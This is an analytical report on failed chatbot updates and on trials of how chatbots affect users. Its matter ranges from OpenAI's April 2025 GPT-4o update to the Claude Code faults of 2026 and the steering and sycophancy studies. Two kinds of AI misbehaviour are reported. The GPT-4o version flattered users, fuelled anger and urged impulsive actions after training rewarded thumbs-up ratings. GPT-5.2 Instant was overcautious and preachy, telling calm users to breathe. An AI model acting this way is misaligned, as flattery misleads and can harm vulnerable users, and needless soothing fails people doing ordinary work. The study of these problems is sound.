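A new version of a model can change every answer people receive, whereas a filter affects only the requests it flags. Developers usually test an update in several ways before releasing it. The published accounts of updates that went wrong show how a bad change can pass every test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI often prepares an update by testing many small training changes separately, then combining the promising ones in a single model. The changes considered for the April update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

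One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even when no single change is at fault. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.8. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.64 overall and the flattering one 0.59, so training favours frankness. The order reverses once the primary signal has less than 60%. Now suppose that three proposed changes each take five percentage points off its weight. Any one of them alone leaves it at 65%, which still favours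 frankness, so a team that tested the changes one at a time would approve all three. Together they reduce it to 55%, and training then favours flattery.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report an experiment that removed the changes one by one, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed.

The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts before release. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. None measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users rather than ordinary ones, such as someone asking for advice about a bad business plan.

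An A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users, also looked good. The company judged such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This was the check most likely to mislead, because training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups. Ratings would rise whether the answers had become better or merely more flattering. A larger test would have measured the rise more precisely, but it would not have shown which of the two had caused it.

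Only the expert testers noticed anything wrong. Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it has since said was wrong. A company that stopped every launch over a vague doubt would release very little, but OpenAI could have responded to the testers' unease with a new measurement. For example, staff could have written 200 prompts in which a user proposes something unwise, and counted how often the old and new versions endorsed it.

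OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It patched the system prompt that night and began rolling back the update on Monday, April 28. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so even a few days of exposure affected a very large number of conversations. OpenAI detected the fault quickly because it appeared in ordinary conversations and reached everyone at once.

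Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early-testing phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates. The most important change was a commitment to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. The sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of the same failure, but testers' judgement might also catch one that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI didn't say how strong testers' concerns must be to block a launch, so outsiders can't check whether it acts on them.

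### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI also said that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. That August, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation got longer. The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent.

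Longer conversations are riskier partly because they contain more replies. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a conversation with 200 replies would have an 87% chance of containing at least one bad one. OpenAI said that parts of the safety training may also degrade as a conversation gets longer, which would raise the risk for each reply.

The company did not explain the mechanism in detail, but a likely contributor is that the model's earlier replies become part of the text it continues, so a small lapse early on can make a larger one more likely later. System cards are developers' reports on their models' safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes direct tests of this effect, which use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models.

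### The October 2025 update for sensitive conversations

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company first defined a good response, using detailed guides, called taxonomies, to the features of such conversations and the behaviour it wanted and didn't want. For example, the model should support a user's relationships with other people and avoid affirming delusions. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal answers, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach.

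The company used the taxonomies to train the model and to measure the result. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from August 15. Except in the last two rows, each figure is the share of answers that an automated grader found acceptable under OpenAI's policies.

| Test | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
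| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm: user expresses intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Threatening hate speech | 0.780 | 0.791 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Attack planning, with images | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The two largest gains came on the two tests written for this update. Other scores changed less, and a few fell slightly, including the score on factual questions. Those questions had nothing to do with distress, so the decline may be a side effect, although it is close to the size that chance could produce.

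OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the August version's score of 0.273 does not mean that it failed most people in distress. Choosing cases this way also tends to exaggerate improvement. If a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, a set of prompts that it failed will include some it would pass on a second try, so a new model could score higher without being better. The 65-point jump is probably too large for this effect to explain all of it, but the effect makes the size of the gain hard to interpret.

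The mental health scores imply 90% fewer failures, but other measurements found smaller improvements. OpenAI estimated a 65% drop in real traffic. Clinicians who rated 677 answers to difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o. That comparison uses an older model as the baseline, which should have made the improvement look larger. OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% reduction would leave about 26% of GPT-4o's failures (0.75 × 0.35), a drop of 74%. The clinicians rated harder conversations than average, which may partly explain why they found a smaller improvement.

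The clinicians also disagreed with each other, with two clinicians reaching the same verdict on an answer 71 to 77% of the time. If each had approved four fifths of answers at random, they would have agreed 68% of the time. The automated score of 92% is therefore more precise than the clinical judgements behind it.

All these figures describe the model's answers. A man who believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts might get an excellent reply and feel no better, or close ChatGPT and ask another chatbot. Only a follow-up study with a comparison group could show whether the update improved anyone's health, and OpenAI's account does not include one.

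The company also estimated how often these situations arise. In a given week:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of active users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

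Even with that spring's 500 million weekly users, 0.07% would be 350,000 people and 0.15% would be 750,000. The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once.

Such rare events are hard to count because, as with safety filters, false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose that 400 in every million users truly show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 300 of them and wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else will flag about 700 people, more than half of them false alarms, and put the rate at 0.07% instead of 0.04%. A detector that misses many real cases could instead underestimate the rate. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

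The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse. Some of these people would have been ill without it, and some may have turned to it because they were ill. A drop in the share next year could mean that people were healthier, or that those in distress had stopped confiding in the chatbot.

### The same measures in 2026

OpenAI went on publishing mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm scores for later models. These scores are hard to follow over time because they can change even when the model does not. In November 2025, OpenAI rescored the August and October versions of GPT-5 for the GPT-5.1 system card. The August version's emotional reliance score rose from 0.507 to 0.688, which reduced the measured gain from the October update from 47 points to 30. GPT-5.1 Instant, the new version for everyday chat, scored a little below the October version on both mental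 health (0.883 against 0.944) and emotional reliance (0.945 against 0.986).

By early 2026, models were nearing full marks on some of the older tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced dynamic tests, in which another program simulates a troubled user and adapts to the model's replies. These tests should better reveal faults that emerge over a long exchange. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, so it can make a conversation seem safer than it is. At a score of 0.90, a conversation with 20 replies would have an 88% chance of including at least one reply that breaks policy if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true figure lower.

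Self-harm was the weakest of the three areas. The table gives dynamic self-harm scores from the March card and two later ones, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026).

| Model | March card | May card | August card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.845 | 0.842 | not listed |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.920 | 0.976 | not listed |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.816 |
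| GPT-5.5 Instant | not released | 0.913 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | not released | not released | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | not released | not released | 0.901 |

GPT-5.3 Instant has three different scores. OpenAI says that its policies, graders and test data change over time, so scores from different cards are not directly comparable. The scores from each new model's own launch card are almost flat, at 0.911, 0.913 and 0.901. The August column alone shows a large improvement in June and then a partial loss.

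OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though the share of unacceptable messages in a test had tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, an increase the company found statistically significant. In favor of release, the new model was much better on health questions and made far fewer factual errors, and the tests leave out the additional safeguards that run in ChatGPT. OpenAI also reported no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm when it tried the model with real users.

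That last reason is weaker than it sounds. The GPT-5.1 card warns that such trials have wide error bars, because they are small and bad answers are rare. Suppose 100,000 people try a new model for a week and 150 of them (0.15%) show signs of suicidal planning. If 8 of the 150 get a bad answer from the old model and 16 from the new one, the rate has doubled, but chance alone would produce a gap that large more than 10% of the time. OpenAI promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why its two kinds of test disagree.

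In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol had regressed on self-harm, so part of Astra's gain in that area may be a recovery.

None of these tests measures excessive caution. GPT-5.2 Instant scored a perfect 1.000 for mental health on the dynamic test in March, yet its users complained about being soothed. The news site Data Phoenix reports that the model told people to take a breath and that they weren't broken, and that some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions in frustration. The test could not detect this problem because telling a calm person to breathe violates no policy.

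OpenAI made GPT-5.3 Instant less preachy. The new model also did slightly worse on self-harm and about 10% worse on one measure of emergency advice, which covers when to ask for more information before referring someone for care. Training for distressed users may have made earlier models too soothing, and removing that tone may have caused the declines, but nobody has shown either, and OpenAI changed many things between these versions.

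### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o lasted less than a week, but the model remained popular for its warmth. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users without giving them time to prepare. Thousands of people protested within hours. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

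Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o, collected from X over nine days. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. Some users said they had spent substantial time learning its quirks and building their work around it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected similar comments in Japanese and English, including one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

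The posts came from only 381 accounts. They are good evidence that the removal distressed some people and of how those people explained their distress. They can't show how common the distress was, because people who didn't mind the removal had little reason to use the hashtag, and people who grieved in private didn't post.

Lai also concludes that taking away users' choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights. The statistical part of the study looked for an association between words about losing a choice and words about rights. But the list of rights words also included words about choice and consent, so the two measures overlap, and Lai acknowledges that the design can't establish cause. The idea is still plausible, since earlier research on software updates found that people adapt better to changes they can opt into.

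OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style. The company said these users' feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more options for adjusting warmth and enthusiasm. GPT-5.1 Instant also scored slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance. That score may be unrelated to the feedback, but a developer who adds warmth because attached users ask for it should expect some risk of deepening their attachment.

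OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, after 15 days' notice. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that the model had come back only for paying subscribers, so that figure understates its popularity among people who could choose it. If one user in twenty had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who did. A usage share also doesn't measure how much losing the model would matter to each user.

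The intervention itself caused distress, which a rollback relieved for subscribers. But distress at losing a model isn't evidence that the model was good for the person, just as discomfort on stopping a drug isn't evidence that the drug was helping. Some of the most attached users may have been among those whom the emotional reliance tests were meant to protect. Posts from nine days in August can't show whether those users were better or worse off six months later.

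Longer notice, or a period in which both models were available, would at least have spared people an abrupt loss, but it would also have kept them in contact with the old model for longer. Nobody has measured how long that overlap should last.

### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

The GPT-4o update changed ChatGPT for everyone within two days. In March and April 2026, three smaller changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, affected different users at different times, and the company took much longer to work out what had happened.

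| Change | Introduced | Undone or fixed | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

The first change deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works through a problem before it answers. At the high setting, the model occasionally took so long that the program appeared to freeze. Internal tests found that medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made medium the default and told users why. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices to make the setting more visible, but most users stayed on the default, and after more complaints the company reversed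 the change. The tests had measured the tradeoff fairly well, but Anthropic had misjudged how users would weigh speed against capability.

The second was an accident. Anthropic meant to save users money by deleting old reasoning once when they returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. Instead, the software deleted it again at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug also made the system keep reprocessing text it would otherwise have stored, which probably explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too fast.

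Staff had trouble reproducing the bug because of two unrelated experiments, one of which hid it in most sessions. Many employees were also using a different build of the program from the public one. The third change, the cap on response length, harmed code quality in a way that weeks of testing had missed.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. A fault confined to a few sessions can barely change the overall average. Suppose that 2% of sessions normally lead to a complaint, and that a bug doubles this rate in the 5% of sessions that have been idle. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.1%, which could pass for ordinary variation. The doubling would be obvious among the idle sessions alone, but only if someone thought to separate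 them.

Anthropic began investigating in early March and published its explanation on April 23, 50 days after the first change. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises the delay, during which some users assumed that they were causing the problem. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that the complaints about the product were right, although the faults lay in the software around the models and not in the models. Other companies' products that used Claude directly through its API were unaffected, so an outside laboratory that tested the model that way would have found nothing wrong.

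Anthropic says users made the diagnosis possible by sending feedback or posting examples that others could reproduce. It now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods for any change that might make the model less capable. It also plans to have more employees use the public version.

Anthropic's account can be partly checked. None of the three faults was active in the latest version between April 10 and April 16, so if they explain the complaints, the complaint rate should have dropped that week among people who had updated. Anthropic has not published the daily counts needed to check this.

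### Reasoning from single cases

A single well-documented case can refute a general claim. The April 2025 update had good offline scores and a favourable A/B test but was still unsafe, so those two results are not enough to establish that an update is safe. Cases can also reveal mechanisms that other developers should look for, such as individually harmless changes that combine badly or a test that reuses the training reward.

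The evidence for what caused a problem is stronger in some cases than in others. Anthropic tested the Claude Code prompt line by line, so it had experimental evidence about the length limits. OpenAI's explanation of the sycophancy is a retrospective diagnosis by people who knew the system well and had a few days to work it out.

A cause proven in one product may be absent from another with different training and users. Counting these cases also can't establish how often updates go wrong. OpenAI released five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, and one failed famously, but the failure rate could be higher than one in five because the others may have had faults that nobody noticed. The cases that become public are mostly those in which many users complained, and a model that gradually made people lonelier would be unlikely to prompt such complaints.

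Calculating a rate would require comparable records for every update, including those that seemed to go well. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists system cards for some minor updates, such as one to GPT-6 Luna on October 29, 2026. These cards would be more useful for calculating a rate if OpenAI also ran a fixed set of tests on each new version, alongside the tests it keeps improving.

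## Trials and follow-up studies of users

OpenAI could grade ChatGPT's answers to people in distress, but those grades didn't measure how the people felt a month later. To learn how a chatbot affects its users, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of it, or to none, and measure every group the same way. Random assignment makes large groups similar on average in everything from income to loneliness, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot.

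Most effects in these trials are small. Researchers often state them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. A rise of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

### Five doses of friendliness

Most trials compare two or three versions of a chatbot, which is too few to trace a dose-response curve. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used activation steering to test five doses of a trait they called relationship-seeking. The trait covers humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They trained a steering vector for this trait in Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, and set the steering strength λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model was unmodified,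 and at −1 it was cold and formal.

Users can get a model to drop its written instructions, which could otherwise have produced a similar range. In simulated conversations, a user asked the model partway through to change its manner, for example to act more like a tool. Models with a written persona shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model, at strengths of 1.5 and −1.5, shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A preliminary study of 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose and that its answers stayed coherent.

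The steering also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. People who used more strongly steered versions therefore got more flattery as well as more warmth, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up and 1,996 had at least one conversation, with about 400 people at each strength. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned half of them to emotional and personal topics and half to debates about UK policy, and gave half of all participants a model that remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation, and about 87% answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

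After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. Averaged over the month, they rated the relationship-seeking versions (0.5 and 1) 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1), but not more helpful. Engagement rose with relationship-seeking up to 0.5 and then fell, so people preferred a moderate level to either extreme. Attachment to the model, seeing it as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future also peaked at 0.5.

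Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for the same trait. Newer models scored higher, and the typical 2025 model matched a steering strength of 0.28. Developers were therefore already moving towards the strength that affected users most.

### Why first impressions choose the wrong dose

In the first conversation, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation as people got used to them (habituation), while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19.

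Developers usually train models on people's ratings of single conversations, so their data resemble the first session. A simplified calculation shows how this could lead them to the wrong dose. Suppose that the effect of λ on engagement follows the curve

engagement = aλ − bλ²

where a is the appeal of more warmth and b is how quickly an excess of it puts people off. The curve peaks at λ = a/2b. The average strengths of the warm and cold versions are 0.75 and −0.75, which are 1.5 apart, and their squared terms cancel. Dividing the advantage of the warm versions by 1.5 therefore gives a. Over the whole month, a is 7.4/1.5, or about 4.9, and a peak at 0.5 means that b is also about 4.9.

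If b stayed the same, a would be about 7.3 in the first session and 2.7 in the last. The most engaging dose would fall from about 0.75 to about 0.3, so a developer who tested the model for one day would choose more than twice the warmth that users preferred after a month. These figures are illustrative, because Kirk and colleagues fitted a more complicated curve and tried no strengths between 0.5 and 1.

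Engagement is also a poor measure of whether a dose is good for people. The dose that participants found most engaging over the month also made them most attached to the model, so a developer who maximised engagement would have maximised attachment without measuring it.

### Attachment without better health

Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. This measure, separation distress, averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all doses, and slightly faster at higher ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, so it may partly reflect that participants were about to lose daily access as the study ended. Over the same month, participants' sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

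Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to one known from addiction research, in which people want something more while enjoying it less. In 23% of participants, liking fell while separation distress rose. They estimate that one more person would fit this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, an increase of about 4 percentage points, though the statistical evidence for it is modest. Even tiny changes counted as signs of dependency, and no participant received a clinical diagnosis.

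To look for attachment in participants' behavior, the researchers also told them at the end that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. After a month of use, 44% accepted. The odds were about twice those in the single-conversation study, which implies a rate of roughly 28% there. Attachment doesn't fully explain the goodbyes, because people who had talked to the coldest version also said goodbye often. Nearly 16% of them felt worse about the model afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions.

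The warm versions slightly improved mood just after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit also shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on longer-term emotional or social health. Emotional health, which combined measures of well-being, anxiety and depression, differed by 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, differed by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10).

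These intervals rule out all but small average effects over four weeks, though a small average effect could still be consistent with severe harm to a few people. If the warm versions worsened the emotional health of one person in a hundred by 2 SD and left everyone else unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.02 SD, well inside the interval.

Discussing emotional topics for a month left people with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than debating policy did. Compared with the single-conversation study, the policy group had improved while the emotional group had stayed the same, so emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful rather than done direct harm.

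That last comparison is weaker than the comparisons between doses, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. The same limit applies to the goodbye rates. Some differences appeared only in the month-long study. Four weeks with a warm version raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points and their belief that AI is really conscious by 4.9 points, while one conversation had no clear effect on either a month later.

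### Trials that compare other features

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. These assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to spend longer with the chatbot did worse on all four.

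Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the time people spent with it, so heavy use might have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier might have talked for longer. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so we can learn little from the study about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

An early version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time. Such a comparison can mislead even in a randomised trial. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people with text 4.4, so six minutes was typical for that voice group but unusually long for a text user. If lonelier people tend to talk longer, matching people by time compares lonelier text users with typical voice users, which makes voice look beneficial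 even if it has no effect.

Sycophancy had a clearer effect. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

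The researchers suggest that a chatbot that always understands makes friends seem less understanding by comparison. With the neutral version, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic version, the gap was only 0.13 points. This gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction, but the researchers did not manipulate the gap separately, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop.

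In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles briefly and choose one to continue with. About 55% chose the sycophantic style, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. A developer that relied on this test would have chosen the style that lowered satisfaction with human company over three weeks.

The two steering and sycophancy trials had opposite results on whether people feel more understood over time. The feeling grew over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial and declined over four in Kirk and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Ibrahim's participants always discussed personal problems, while half of Kirk's debated policy. The questions also differed, and Kirk's included whether people felt connected to the AI. Neither result safely supports a general rule about habituation.

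Some user reactions change within days. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version drew on a survey the user had filled in, another on summaries of earlier conversations, and a third had no personal information. On the first day, people with either personalised version were less willing to take its advice than people with the third. By the fifth day, the gap for the survey version had roughly halved, from 0.39 points to about 0.19.

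The researchers suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. But the memory version had nothing to remember on the first day, and people were almost as reluctant to take its advice. Its instructions for personalising answers might therefore have caused the reluctance. A one-day test would have detected the problem but overstated how long it lasted.

Over the five days, participants felt closer to the chatbot and saw it as more competent and useful, whether or not it was personalised. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure. But every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of using one from the effects of answering the same questions each day.

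Fewer trials compare a chatbot with something other than a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either using the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. After 21 days, they found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would need a true difference of about 0.4 SD to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial could easily have missed effects as small as those in the larger studies.

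People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more. The measure combined helpful and harmful effects, so a high score did not necessarily mean harm. The researchers did not assign people to see the chatbot as humanlike, so those who saw it that way may have differed in other ways.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked again two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes advice. Because so many people follow the advice, bad advice is a more serious risk than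 the unchanged well-being might suggest.

### When people stop using AI

Researchers can also measure a chatbot's effect by taking it away from people who already use it. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services and detected ChatGPT messages sent from any device.

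The table shows how the 14-day group differed from the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks after they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | not measured |
| Feeling competent | no significant difference | +0.18 |
| Feeling in control of one's life | no significant difference | +0.18 |
| Emotional state | no significant difference | no significant difference |

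People who stopped using AI also reported more social support. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with coworkers instead of consulting AI, and they did not report working longer hours. Zhao and colleagues think AI may displace these small exchanges even when people don't use it for company.

The effects on competence and control appeared only in the later survey, so a study that ended with the intervention would have missed them. But a result can become statistically significant after only a small change, and only 442 people answered the later survey. People in the 14-day group also said they were still using AI less, although the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference between the groups. The delay may be real, or it may be due to chance or to who answered the survey.

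The two groups also dropped out at different rates. Among people told to stop for 14 days, 86% completed the final survey of the intervention, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Money is a likely reason, since the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. Even if stopping had no effect on loneliness, a false effect of 0.10 SD would appear if the people who left the one-day group had become about 0.4 SD less lonely than those who stayed, while leavers and stayers in the 14-day group were alike. If leavers differed from stayers in the same way in both groups, the difference would have to be about 0.85 SD to produce the same false effect, which is much less plausible.

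Zhao and colleagues reanalysed the data to allow for dropout and got similar results. The study's other problem is that participants knew which group they were in. Someone who has given up AI for two weeks may report feeling more sociable because they expected to.

The trial also provides little evidence about withdrawal in the people most attached to AI. Every participant had agreed to stop in exchange for $40 a week, which the users who grieved when OpenAI removed GPT-4o might have refused to do. Few participants used ChatGPT mainly for companionship.

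Withdrawing an AI system can also affect how people work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants had an AI assistant for most of a set of problems and then lost it without warning, while the others worked alone throughout. The table shows the results for the last three problems, which everyone did without help. There was no penalty for skipping a problem, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

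| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI at any point | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, original design | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The original fractions experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying answers. This excluded 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with AI, so those who remained in the group without AI were unusually skilled. In the improved version, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

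People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost as many as people who had never had the AI. Hints may be safer, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted to learn may have been more likely to ask for hints.

These effects appeared after 10 to 15 minutes. They may come from lost practice, since someone who copies eleven answers misses eleven chances to practise fractions, or from annoyance at losing a convenient tool. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the difference would have lasted until the next day. The experiments also don't show whether months of use would make it larger.

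### Following users for a year

Researchers can observe people for much longer if they don't control what those people do. But then users and non-users, or heavy and light users, may differ from the start.

Suppose a woman moves to a new city, loses touch with her friends and then, feeling lonely, starts talking to a chatbot. A single survey would show that she is lonely and uses a chatbot, but not which came first. Researchers could wrongly conclude that the chatbot made her lonely, when her loneliness led her to use it. This is called reverse causation. Repeated surveys help because researchers can check which change came first.

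Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. They ran four surveys at four-month intervals, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. In each survey, 26 to 30% of people reported using chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

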